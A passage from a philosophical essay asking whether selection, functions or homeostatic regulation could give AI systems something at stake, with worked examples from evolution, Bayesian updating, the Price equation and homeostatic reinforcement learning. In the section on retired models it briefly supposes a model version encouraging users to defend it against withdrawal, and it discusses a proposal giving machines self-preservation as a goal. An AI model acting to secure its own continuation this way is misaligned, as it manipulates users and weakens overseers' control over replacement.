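| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.353 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.353 |

The mean fitness is 1.7, and dividing by it makes the new frequencies add up to 1. Suppose a detective has three suspects, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and finds a clue that has probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 depending on whether the first, second or third suspect did it. By Bayes' rule, the suspects' new probabilities are 0.294, 0.353 and 0.353. The frequencies correspond to the prior, fitness to the likelihood and mean fitness to the overall probability of the clue. Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same number doesn't change the new probabilities, so likelihoods of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give the same result as fitnesses of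 1, 2 and 3.

The ideal result of post-training with a KL penalty has the same form as one generation of selection among answers. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 0.693 and 1.099, and $\beta$ is 1, the multipliers are 1, 2 and 3.

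Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, credits Harper and Shalizi with independently noticing the match between selection and Bayes' rule in 2009, but thinks people have overstated its significance. Shalizi (2009) showed in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. This does not mean that everything that follows the equation is inference. For example, the market shares of three companies growing at different rates also follow it.

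Bayesian updating is also an unusually simple case of selection, because the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how probable the other hypotheses are. In evolution, a type's fitness may depend on the whole population, as Harper (2009) points out in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*. For example, a rare colour may protect a moth because birds have not learned to look for it.

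Selection also stops matching Bayesian updating once there is mutation. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, but a mutation can introduce a type that was not in the population before. The Bayesian reading therefore leaves out the source of new variants, which is a large part of evolution.

### Frank's equation and what it leaves out

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank covers more ground in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. The Price equation, named after George Price, splits the change in the average of any trait $\theta$ into two parts:

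$$\Delta\bar\theta=\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta)+\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here $w$ is relative fitness, a type's fitness divided by the mean. The covariance is the change due to some types becoming more common, and the other term is the change due to offspring differing from their parents.

Suppose microbes of types A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 micrometres long, and offspring are as long as their parents. The average length rises from 1.7 to 2.059 micrometres, entirely through the covariance between relative fitness and length. That covariance is the slope of relative fitness against length, 0.588, times the variance in length, 0.61, or 0.359. Frank calls the slope the *force* and the variance the *metric*. If all the microbes were equally long, the metric would be zero, and selection could not change the average however strongly it favoured length.

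Adding a bias term, for influences such as momentum, and a noise term gives the general law:

$$\Delta\theta=\mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Gradient descent has a force and a metric too. In the earlier example, a training step raised the score of "mat" by 0.05, which is the force (the slope of 0.5) multiplied by the metric (the step size of 0.1). Engineers choose the metric in training, whereas in evolution it comes from the variation within the population.

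Frank explains why an equation about populations can apply to a single set of weights. As a population bunches up around its average, the slope of fitness across its members approaches the gradient at one point. Calculating the change in the average then requires only the force, the metric, the bias and the noise, not the frequencies. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (2022) makes a related connection from the biological side, noting that when selection is weak and the population large, replicator dynamics become a gradient flow that raises average fitness.

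The Price equation is too general to show that the things it describes have something to lose. Frank calls it "purely descriptive", because relative fitness is by definition a type's new frequency divided by its old one, so the equation holds for anything that has frequencies. Suppose half the pebbles on a beach are soft and half are hard, and a century of waves destroys 80% of the soft ones and 20% of the hard ones. Hard pebbles now make up 80% of those left, and the Price equation accounts exactly for the rise in average hardness, even though pebbles have nothing to lose.

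The equation has no term for what happens when a variant becomes rarer. A microbe may die, the detective turns to other suspects, and a model in post-training writes an answer less often. The stakes that organisms have depend on these details, so the fact that the same equation describes evolution and training cannot show that training gives models those stakes.

### Does it matter that gradient descent kills nothing?

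Natural selection changes a population of microbes as some die or fail to reproduce, without changing the individual microbes. Pretraining normally adjusts a single set of weights slightly at every step. In this respect it resembles an animal learning during its life more than a species evolving.

Evolution and training also find improvements differently. Iacovacci treats each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated subject. The effect on fitness shows only after the mutation has happened. A training program instead calculates in advance which small changes to the weights would reduce the loss.

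Some training methods do discard variants. Frank describes *evolution strategies*, which test many slightly different settings of the weights and move towards the ones that did best. Other methods train several agents side by side and occasionally replace a weak one with a copy of a strong one. In principle, though, such a method could end with the same weights as gradient descent. The two resulting files would then be identical, and it is hard to see how only one of them could have something to lose because other variants were deleted during its training.

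#### Copies that somebody else makes

A language model does not reproduce, since people and programs copy its file, but this seems a weak reason to deny that it has anything to lose. Commercial banana plants are seedless and also rely on people, who multiply them by replanting shoots, yet a banana plant still dies without water. People have also copied popular photographs millions of times and let others disappear, but this selection does not give any photograph something to lose.

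#### A criterion from outside

Engineers choose a model's loss function, but breeders chose the criterion for greyhounds, and a greyhound's hunger is no less its own for that.

Frank contrasts natural selection with most learning algorithms, which start with a known measure of performance and calculate the update from it. In nature, nobody specifies the measure beforehand, and relative fitness is whatever the actual change in frequencies turns out to be. An organism can have high fitness only by living long enough to reproduce, or to help its relatives reproduce, so its success depends on maintaining itself. Breeders add a requirement to this one, because the fastest greyhound must also breathe and digest. A set of weights can achieve a low loss on text without doing anything to keep itself in existence, and this difference doesn't depend on who chose the criterion.

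### Checkpoints and retired models

During a long training run, a program saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. Developers test them, build on the best and eventually delete many of the rest. Companies also retire whole models when better ones arrive. Both practices are closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because several candidates exist at once and the poor ones disappear.

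Models also have a kind of descent, since developers often start a new version from an old one's weights. The new version begins with everything the old one learned. Most animals pass on their genes but not what they learned. Frank compares algorithms that pass on learned values to cultural or "Lamarckian" inheritance, after the naturalist Lamarck, who thought organisms passed on traits acquired during life.

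Suppose a company runs three versions of a model on 50, 30 and 20 servers, then reassigns the servers by multiplying each version's current share by its usefulness, in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. The versions get about 29, 35 and 35 servers, as the microbes would. A version that loses servers runs less often, and one that loses them all may eventually vanish. The versions have only the causal stake that any model has if a laboratory deletes poor predictors, since the people who run the servers could keep a useless version forever at little cost.

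Selection among versions could, however, have effects that nobody intended. If users protest when a company withdraws a version they like, versions that people become attached to will tend to last longer, even if no one trained them to be likeable. A later version might encourage users to defend it. Its continued existence would then depend partly on what it did, which is much closer to having a causal stake. That stake would come from the dependence rather than from selection, so it would be the same if an engineer had programmed the behaviour directly and no earlier versions had existed.

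### Functions that come from history

Selection might give a model's parts a standard they can fail to meet, even if it doesn't give the model something to lose. *Selected-effects* theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s, hold that the function of a trait is whatever it was selected for. Zebras probably have stripes because stripes deterred biting flies, which helped striped zebras leave more offspring. If so, the function of the stripes is to deter flies, and stripes that fail to do this are malfunctioning. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) emphasizes that the function depends on what happened in the past, not on what anybody now thinks stripes are for. If the theory is right, history can supply norms that don't come from an outside observer.

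The traditional theory of function requires reproduction, which makes it hard to apply to neurons because they don't have offspring. But some neurons last longer than others because of what they do. Garson therefore widens the theory so that a function is an activity that caused a trait to reproduce *or persist* better than others in a population. On this account, an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one has acquired a behaviour with a new function.

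An obvious objection to Garson's account is that hard pebbles persist better than soft ones. Garson first replied that pebbles don't affect one another's chances of persisting and so don't form a population. Critics then gave the example of stones in a rock tumbler, which grind one another down. Garson now requires the members of a population to affect one another through their use of a common resource, as two mice do when they race for the same food pellet. Stones in a tumbler don't share or compete for a resource, so they don't meet this requirement.

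#### Do a network's parts have functions?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as "a form of artificial selection" and take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing the loss. Garson's theory gives this some support, because it counts trial-and-error learning as a source of functions. But the theory also requires a population, which is harder to find in training. Successive settings of the weights never exist at the same time, so they cannot compete. Circuits within one network might compete, since they share a limited number of artificial neurons and one circuit's growth can leave fewer for the others. The versions on the servers meet this requirement more easily, because they use the same machines.

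In Millikan's original theory, a mechanism whose function is to produce other things can pass functions on to its products. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that these *derived* functions already cover traits that first appear during an organism's life. A trained circuit could perhaps get its function this way from the training program that produced it.

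Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, find it clearer that training is learning than that it is selection, but hold that learning may be enough to give a model functions. They distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from broader functions that it may acquire in post-training. Suppose most writers repeat the myth that Napoleon was very short. A model that repeats it when continuing a sentence about his height succeeds at next-token prediction. If people later rewarded the model for true statements, it has also acquired the function of stating facts, and the same continuation fails at that function.

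Some of a model's errors would then count as mistakes by a standard that comes from its own history. The model can have such a function without being accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack.

#### Whose standard is it?

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference abstract from 2026, argues that a system's function depends on what people now design, deploy or use it for. A chatbot that people use to answer questions has that function even if its training only rewarded predicting text. Its parts then have the function of contributing to this, even if no engineer knows how they work. The abstract compares these parts to minerals in Roman concrete, which make the concrete last in seawater by forming structures the Romans knew nothing about.

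This fits how engineers talk about faults, but it makes a model's norms like a thermostat's, which belong to whoever sets the dial. The historical theory is therefore better for someone who wants models to have norms of their own. Its drawback is that the historical standard may be one that nobody, including the model, has any reason to care about, as when a model trained on myths is now used as an encyclopedia.

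Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to applying the historical theory of functions to language models. The theory became credible by explaining creatures selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu argues that it is no longer convincing when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. The objection is about how a model's states could have meaning, but it may be even stronger when the question is whether a model has anything at stake. Failing to feed or flee endangers an animal whichever theory of functions is correct, while continuing a sentence badly endangers a model only if someone decides to replace it.

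### A function is not yet a stake

A worker honeybee's sting protects the colony. When she stings a mammal, the sting's barbs usually catch in the skin, and she fatally injures herself pulling away. Workers rarely reproduce, so selection shaped the sting through the success of their relatives, mainly the queen's other offspring. Selection can therefore produce a part whose function harms the individual that has it.

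Sterile workers are another reason not to base what an organism has at stake on its reproductive success. A worker with no prospect of offspring still needs food and warmth, and she can starve. She seems to have something to lose, even though her death barely affects how many descendants she leaves.

Philosophers make the opposite point with a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of a living person. The copy has a heart that pumps blood, but no ancestors and so no history of selection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes that, under selected-effects theories, the copy has no functions, and no thoughts about the world if thoughts depend on functions. The book calls this "an arguably bad result".

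A defender of the theory can accept the result. Garson, for example, offers the theory as an account of what functions are in nature, not in every case we can imagine. Some of the duplicate's neurons would also soon outlast others and so acquire functions. But neither reply makes it plausible that the duplicate has nothing to lose in its first minute, since it would drown if it landed face down in the water.

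Removing the history of selection from a bacterium or a language model takes away its functions but doesn't change whether it has anything at stake. A bacterium that formed by chance would run out of energy as quickly as one with three billion years of ancestors. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained model, the resulting model would predict text just as well as the original and would be no easier to harm.

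A candle flame has causal stakes because its own activity keeps it burning, yet Garson counts flames among the things that have no functions. A circuit in a trained network may have a function but no stakes. So the dilemma's second option seems right, at least for causal stakes. They come from present self-maintenance, and selection explains why organisms are so good at maintaining themselves.

Selection tends to remove organisms whose expectations do not suit the conditions they can live in, which helps explain why an organism's surprise is often a sign of danger. But selection acts on reproduction, and what helps an organism reproduce may be surprising, dangerous or both.

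### The spider that stays at home

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) argues against Seth's reliance on prediction using the example of a male funnel-web spider, which lives in a den and ambushes passing prey. He must leave the den to mate, because no female will come to him. Staying there spares him the uncertainties outside, but a male who always chose the less surprising option would leave no offspring. Godfrey-Smith calls this a Darwinian version of the dark-room objection.

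Seth answers the ordinary dark-room objection by saying that an organism must let some things change so that others can stay the same. A hungry animal, for example, leaves a dark room to keep its blood sugar stable. This doesn't explain the behavior of the spider, which is already fed and safe, because reproduction, as Godfrey-Smith says, isn't a matter of keeping something the same.

A defender of active inference could argue that the spider has a strong prior for meeting a female, which makes an empty den surprising. Leaving would also be unsurprising if surprisal applied to the usual life course of a male, as in the path-based version of Friston's principle. Both accounts may describe the behaviour correctly, but they make low surprisal a measure of doing what successful males do, even when that shortens the male's life, as leaving the den may well do.

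#### The coral that never finds out

Some corals reproduce by releasing large numbers of eggs and sperm into the sea in response to cues from their surroundings. These are wasted unless neighbouring corals release theirs at the same time, so that eggs and sperm can meet. The coral never learns the result, so good timing can't make its later sensations any more predictable.

Godfrey-Smith takes this to show that action is for getting things done, whether or not the organism registers the consequences. In this one respect, the coral is like a deployed language model, which can also give a good or bad answer without receiving any signal about which it was. The coral's timing presumably has a function in Garson's sense, so it can fail to meet a standard, but a coral that releases its eggs on the wrong night is no less healthy the next day.

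#### Does the population find out instead?

One reply is that the error shows up in the population, as genes for good timing become more common relative to genes for bad timing. Campbell (2016) develops this idea in general terms in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*. Campbell argues that natural selection performs Bayesian updates and that any Bayesian update also minimizes free energy, so selection does too.

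If one treats each microbe type's fitness, divided by the highest fitness of 3, as the probability of an observation, the population's average is 1.7/3, or 0.567, and the surprisal is 0.568 nats. After one generation, the average rises to 0.686 and the surprisal falls to 0.376 nats. In that sense, the population fits its surroundings better.

Godfrey-Smith answers that moving from the individual to the population changes the theory too much. "Prediction" becomes a metaphor, and, as Paul Griffiths pointed out in discussion, the theory no longer limits what any individual does. The calculation supports this, because it uses each type's number of offspring and nothing about its sensations, so the fittest type could lead a calm or chaotic life.

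Biologists have found that selection can favour types whose reproductive success varies little. Godfrey-Smith argues that this isn't a general reason to avoid surprise, because a big enough success outweighs the advantage of steadiness. Suppose one plant leaves 2 offspring every year, while another leaves 1 in dry years and 3 in wet years. If dry and wet years are equally common, both average 2, but over one year of each the steady type multiplies by 4 and the variable type by only 3. If the variable type left 5 offspring in wet years, it would multiply by 5 and win, even though its results are much harder to predict.

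A fall in a population's free energy doesn't guarantee that the population will survive. Suppose a drought cuts the fitness of all three microbes by 90%. Their frequencies still change as before, to 0.294, 0.353 and 0.353, and the surprisal, measured against the new highest fitness, falls by the same amount. But a population of 1,000 shrinks to 170 in one generation and to 35 in the next.

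## Artificial agents that regulate internal variables

AXIOM and Wen's imaginary laboratory assistant have goals, but neither has an internal state of its own to keep within bounds. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, by contrast, an agent is rewarded for moving internal variables, such as a simulated energy level, closer to a set point. It seeks food when its energy is low and stops when it has had enough, so it comes closer than a language model to having a stake in what happens to it.

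### Reward as the relief of a need

In most reinforcement learning, a designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They describe that state as a point $H=(h_1,\dots,h_N)$ in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. The *drive* measures how far the point is from the set point $H^*$:

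$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

An outcome $K$, such as a meal, moves the body from $H$ to $H+K$. Its reward is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$r=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

For one variable, with $n=2$ and $m=1$, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds three units.

| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
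|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | +27 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The same meal gives a positive reward when the agent is hungry and a negative one when it is nearly full. The squared distance also makes the agent risk-averse. At level 4, three certain units give a reward of 27, while an even chance of six units or none gives 18 on average.

Other values of $n$ and $m$ make needs compete. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, the drive for a single variable is still the squared distance, so the hungry agent's meal is still worth 27. If the agent is also 8 units short of water, the meal is worth only 8.8. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that one need can suppress another in animals, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

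### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its deviation from the set point. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. For a path that ends at the set point, adding up the rewards gives

$$\sum_t\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive, $D(H_0)$, so the path with the most reward is the one with the least total deviation.

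This requires $\gamma$ to be less than 1. An agent at level 4 could rise to 7 and then to 10, or drop to 1 and then rise to 10. Without discounting, each path earns 36, because the larger recovery makes up for the fall. With $\gamma=0.9$, the path through 7 earns 35.1 and the path through 1 earns 27.9.

Minimizing deviation and maximizing reward are equivalent only if the path also ends at the set point, which excludes death. Suppose reaching level 0 ends the run. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that stays at level 4 forever has a total deviation of 360, while one that drops straight to 0 and dies has a total of 100. Minimizing deviation would therefore favour death, whereas maximizing reward favours staying at 4, which earns 0, over dying, which earns −64.

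The third condition is that the agent's estimate of how a meal will affect its body must be right on average. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals make this estimate from taste and smell, because digestion takes too long to guide learning.

#### Findings in animals

This assumption helps explain a result from 1969. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it directly to the stomach. When water arrived by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped. In the model, reward depends on the taste of water, and the water that actually arrives changes the body's internal state.

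Taste can also mislead. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues fitted simulated agents to the behaviour of sodium-deprived rats, which prefer sodium to potassium (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, 2023). Like real rats, the agents also sought lithium, which tastes like sodium to rats but does not replace it. The agents' reward prediction errors followed the same pattern as dopamine signals in the rats' brains, growing with deprivation and shrinking as the need was met.

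Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus $T$ to its reward. If $T$ is 6, the three-unit meal at level 9 gives a reward of +3 instead of −3. The agent then behaves as if its set point were 11 and overeats.

The theory also covers preparing for a need before it arises. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up before the ethanol reduces the total deviation from normal temperature.

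An animal cannot learn that a fatal temperature is bad by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore tested whether agents would avoid extremes they had never experienced. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and ran each for 1,500 trials. The largest deviation was 61 units, which shows that learning can keep an agent within bounds. However, the drive does not include a lethal limit, and if that limit had been 60 units, at least one agent would have died.

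### When the drive is a surprisal

Keramati and Gutkin propose that the drive is equivalent to surprisal in Friston's theory. For squared distance, the match is easy to see. Suppose an agent's preferences for its energy level follow a bell curve with mean $h^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The surprisal of level $h$ is then

$$-\ln\tilde p(h)=\frac{(h-h^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

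The surprisal is the squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The constant cancels when one subtracts the surprisal after a meal from the surprisal before it. If $\sigma$ is 3, the hungry agent's reward of 27 corresponds to a fall in surprisal of 1.5 nats.

The agents in these simulations have exact access to their own internal state, so free energy equals surprisal. An agent that sensed its energy unreliably would need beliefs about it, and free energy could then exceed surprisal. An active inference agent can reduce free energy directly, whereas a homeostatic agent must compute rewards and learn from them.

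The bell curve is better understood as a preference than as a description of how often an organism is in each state, which is how Keramati and Gutkin, like Friston, interpret it. An agent that spends its life at level 4 because food is scarce still has a set point of 10. If the set point fell to 4, the drive would drop from 36 to 0 without the agent eating anything, just as the starving cell's surprisal dropped. Keramati and Gutkin keep the set point fixed, but suggest that adaptive set points could help explain addiction and obesity.

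### Simulated animals that learn to walk and eat

These early agents chose among a few actions. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews versions that use deep learning, including some that learn from images and one that gives each need its own competing sub-agent. It also cites work with a physical robot.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints. Every 0.05 seconds, its neural network received 27 numbers about its posture and movement, 40 about the distance to food, and two about its levels of a "red" and a "blue" nutrient. In the basic version, each level fell by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball of food of the matching colour raised it by 0.1. The run ended in "death" if either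 level went outside the range from −1 to 1. An animal that started with both levels at the set point of 0 could therefore last about five and a half minutes of simulated time without eating.

The reward was 100 times the decrease in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting the body. The agent learned to walk because it had to reach food, although the posture penalty presumably helped.

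The researchers then tested how the trained animals coped with unbalanced food, a problem that biologists have studied in real ones. Suppose every ball contains 0.08 of red and 0.02 of blue. Over 8,000 steps, the basic body uses up 1.2 of each, and no number of balls replaces both exactly. The best compromise depends on the animal's metabolism:

| Metabolism | Balls to eat | Result |
|---|---|---|
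| The nutrients are separate | About 18 | 0.24 too much red, 0.84 too little blue |
| A surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other | 24 | Both balanced |
| The red level never changes | 60 | Blue balanced, extra red discarded |

The trained animals roughly followed all three patterns, which biologists have seen in locusts, even though the reward and learning method were the same each time. In a further experiment, raising the weight on blue from 1 to 16 times the weight on red gradually moved the first pattern towards the third. The match was worse when food was mostly red and the nutrients were separate. In that case the animals ate too much red, apparently because they kept looking for blue as they had in training. The averages include only runs in which the animal survived.

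During these tests the network's weights stayed fixed, as a language model's usually do after training. The animal no longer learned, but its nutrient levels still affected its behavior. A language model ordinarily has no internal variable that is depleted as it runs.

### What a simulated death costs the agent

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave one agent control of all the food. At each step it could eat or pass food to a partner that had no other source. Each agent's energy was either high or low, with preferred probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and its drive was the surprisal of its state under those preferences. Going from low to high energy therefore reduced the drive by 2.94 nats. If either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row, the run ended for both.

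The feeder rarely shared, even when it could observe its partner's energy. It learned to share only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. In another version, the agents moved along a grid, and the feeder had to infer its partner's energy from an outward "expression". Pairs lasted about 350 steps without the added drive, and about 2,100 to 2,800 steps with it when the feeder had learned to read the expression. An unfed partner takes about 333 steps to fall from the set point to the lower limit, so the feeder gave it little or no food without the added drive.

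Yoshida and Man present this as a result about empathy, but it also bears on how much the feeder loses when its run ends. The feeder repeatedly ended its own run by letting its partner starve, and it did not learn to prevent this. The reward formula helps explain why. An agent at its set point can't reduce its drive any further, so the highest total reward it can get from then on is zero, which is also what it gets if the run ends there. An agent that dies with a deficit loses only the reward it could still have gained by reducing that deficit. Unlike a well-fed animal, which flees from a predator, a well-fed agent with this reward would have no reason to flee unless its designer added another variable, such as injury.

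### Machines that depend on their own decisions

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overall goal. They drew on soft robotics because a soft body can tear, and sensors throughout it can detect the damage. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) describes their aim as an "artificial equivalent of feeling". Damasio regards feelings as the mental expression of how well the body is regulating itself, at least in organisms that can have mental states.

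In later work, Yoshida and Man define a *vulnerable* body as one whose internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. In one of their simulations, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and must wait for its partner to feed it.

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) applies the idea to a program that classifies handwritten digits. "Ingesting" a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the program's learning rate, which controls how much each example changes its weights, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it. Every 100 images, the program tests both ingesting the digit and not ingesting it on recent examples, and ingests it only if that would make the program more accurate. Man and colleagues say this gives the classifier "skin in the game".

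They tested it by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every image of a 0 was labeled "nine". Without swaps, a classifier with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, the constant-rate classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic classifier's continued to improve.

Vulnerability probably does not explain this advantage. The program tests whether a different learning rate would help, which is useful when labels keep changing, and the experiment did not compare it with a program that could test and choose learning rates freely. In the published pseudocode, the effect of a digit depends on the label the program *gives* it. A 2 that it mistakes for a 7 raises the learning rate, just as a real 7 would, so a mistake never has an unexpected effect. The classifier also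 keeps running however badly it performs, although Man and colleagues write that the object of the game is "simply to keep playing the game".

### RECLAIM, in which bad predictors dissolve

A proposal from May 2026 ties prediction error to persistence more directly. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, describes RECLAIM, a population of small neural networks that live on a grid and feed on streams of data. Each network, or *unit*, has an energy budget:

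$$E_{t+1}=E_t+\alpha\,C_tV_t-\beta K_t-c,\qquad C_t=\frac{V_{\text{in}}}{V_{\text{repr}}}\,e^{-\text{error}_t}$$

The unit gains energy by processing a volume of data $V_t$. It gains more if it predicts the next data accurately and uses few active nodes ($V_{\text{repr}}$) relative to the size of its input ($V_{\text{in}}$). It spends energy on computation ($K_t$) and a fixed amount on upkeep ($c$). If its energy reaches zero, the program removes it. A unit with a large enough surplus can divide, and its offspring inherits a mutated copy of its network.

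For a stream of zeros and ones, $e^{-\text{error}}$ is the probability the unit gave to the digit that arrived. Suppose a perfect prediction brings in 10 units of energy and the unit uses 4 per step. Its reserve stays level if it gives the arriving digits a probability of 0.4. If it keeps giving them 0.2, it takes in 2 and uses 4, so a reserve of 100 runs out after 50 steps.

However, free energy does not fully determine which units last. A unit's energy depends on the average probability it gives to the data, while its average surprisal depends on the logarithm of that probability at each step. With the same energy use as before, a unit that always gives a probability of 0.5 gains 5 units of energy per step and has an average surprisal of 0.69 nats. One that alternates between 0.99 and 0.05 gains an average of 5.2 per step, although its average surprisal is 1.50 nats. The second unit accumulates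 energy faster despite having higher free energy, so Zare's claim that units persist by minimizing free energy fails in cases like this one.

Zare has not tested RECLAIM. The paper makes six predictions for later experiments to test, including that units will specialize in different kinds of data and that their networks will grow. It does not claim that the units would be conscious or physically produce their own components.

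### From a labelled number to a living cell

"Energy" means very different things in these systems. The table shows what happens to the three kinds of stakes as the dependence on energy becomes more physical.

| System | Causal stakes | Normative stakes | Felt stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number labelled "energy" | None | The designer's standard | No evidence |
| A number whose zero ends the episode | Only by the program's rule | The designer's standard | No evidence |
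| A robot whose battery runs flat | In continuing to run | A limited standard of its own | No evidence |
| A robot that must repair its parts | In continuing to exist | A standard of its own | Unknown |
| A cell | In continuing to exist | A standard of its own | Unknown |

#### A number labelled "energy"

Calling a variable "energy" or "stress" doesn't make a program's continued operation depend on it. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) defines an agent's "homeostatic deficit" as half the squared distance of its internal variables from their set point, and describes this deficit as the agent's "discomfort". The agent learns faster when its stress variable is high. Renaming that variable would not change the agent's behavior, and the agent keeps running however large the deficit becomes.

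The designer also decides what the set point means. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes using an agent's internal states as rewards and to control other parts of the agent, and suggests that these states could represent survival or a measure of well-being. An agent can fail to meet such a standard, but only in the sense that its internal state differs from the setting the designer chose, as a cold room's temperature differs from a thermostat's setting.

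#### A number whose zero ends the episode

A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state is defined by what it does, can argue that the simulated four-legged animal and the units in RECLAIM already have what matters. In real animals, a lack of nutrients causes hunger, which makes food more rewarding and leads them to search for it. The simulated animal has a state that does the same, and it also balances one need against another. Its death ends its activity in the only world it can act in, as ours does.

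One reply is that a simulated death does not end the agent. Early in training, the four-legged animal would have died dozens of times in each round of 300,000 steps. Each time, the same network started again with the animal's nutrients restored, and it learned partly from these deaths.

This reply works less well against RECLAIM, where the program deletes the particular network that ran out of energy. That network ceases to exist unless somebody has saved a copy. But the energy does not power the network, whereas a cell needs its energy to keep functioning. If a programmer removed the rule that deletes networks at zero, a network with an energy of −50 would go on computing as before, on the same electricity.

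The functionalist may answer that the rule is a law of nature in the simulated world, but that would give the unit causal stakes only within the simulation. The functionalist case is stronger for felt stakes, since feelings might depend on how a system is organized rather than on what keeps it running. But a thermostat with a heater also has a state that is caused by cold and leads to warming, so the functionalist has to explain how much more organization a feeling requires.

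#### A robot whose battery runs flat

When a robot's battery is empty, its motors and computer stop, whether or not anyone wrote a rule for this. In a simulation, a number only represents this effect. Low charge can also make it harder for the robot to recharge, which is vulnerability in Yoshida and Man's sense.

The robot must also meet a standard that its designer cannot simply choose. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to recharge itself and needs 8% of its charge to return to its dock. If the designer sets it to turn back at 5%, that setting is too low, whatever the designer intended, because the robot will run out of power before it reaches the dock.

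A robot that runs out of charge stops working but isn't destroyed. It can lie on the floor for a week and start again as soon as someone carries it to its charging dock. Similarly, an agent built on a language model that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would stop when the money ran out, but its weights could stay on a disk until someone paid to run it again.

#### A robot that must repair its parts

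Suppose instead that the robot's joints wear out within a month and that only the robot replaces them. If it neglects them, it becomes unable to make repairs, and charging the battery no longer helps. Such a robot is precarious in much the way an organism is, because the parts that do the upkeep also need upkeep. An engineer might rebuild it after it fails, but until then its own activity kept it in existence.

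How far a robot can maintain itself depends on which parts it can renew. A robot that can replace its wheels but not the arm that fits them will last only as long as the arm. One that takes new joints from a shelf also depends on the people who stock the shelf, though animals also depend on food they do not make. A robot's control program may be easy to copy into another robot, in which case the body has causal stakes that the program lacks.

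Such a robot's conditions would be good or bad for the robot itself, depending on whether they allowed it to continue its repairs. Man and Damasio's proposal gives a reason to ask whether the robot would also feel these conditions, but a sensor that detects a tear does not show that the robot feels pain.

#### A cell

A cell has to keep renewing almost all of its parts, including those it uses to find food. Running out of energy therefore damages its means of getting more, and no designer has to connect the two. The robot could in principle come close to this.

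The cell does not need to calculate a drive or a reward for this dependence to exist. If it swims towards sugar, an observer can describe its hunger as a squared distance from a set point, but the cell would starve without food whether or not anyone described it that way. Neither the drive nor the chemistry of starvation shows whether starving feels like anything to the cell.
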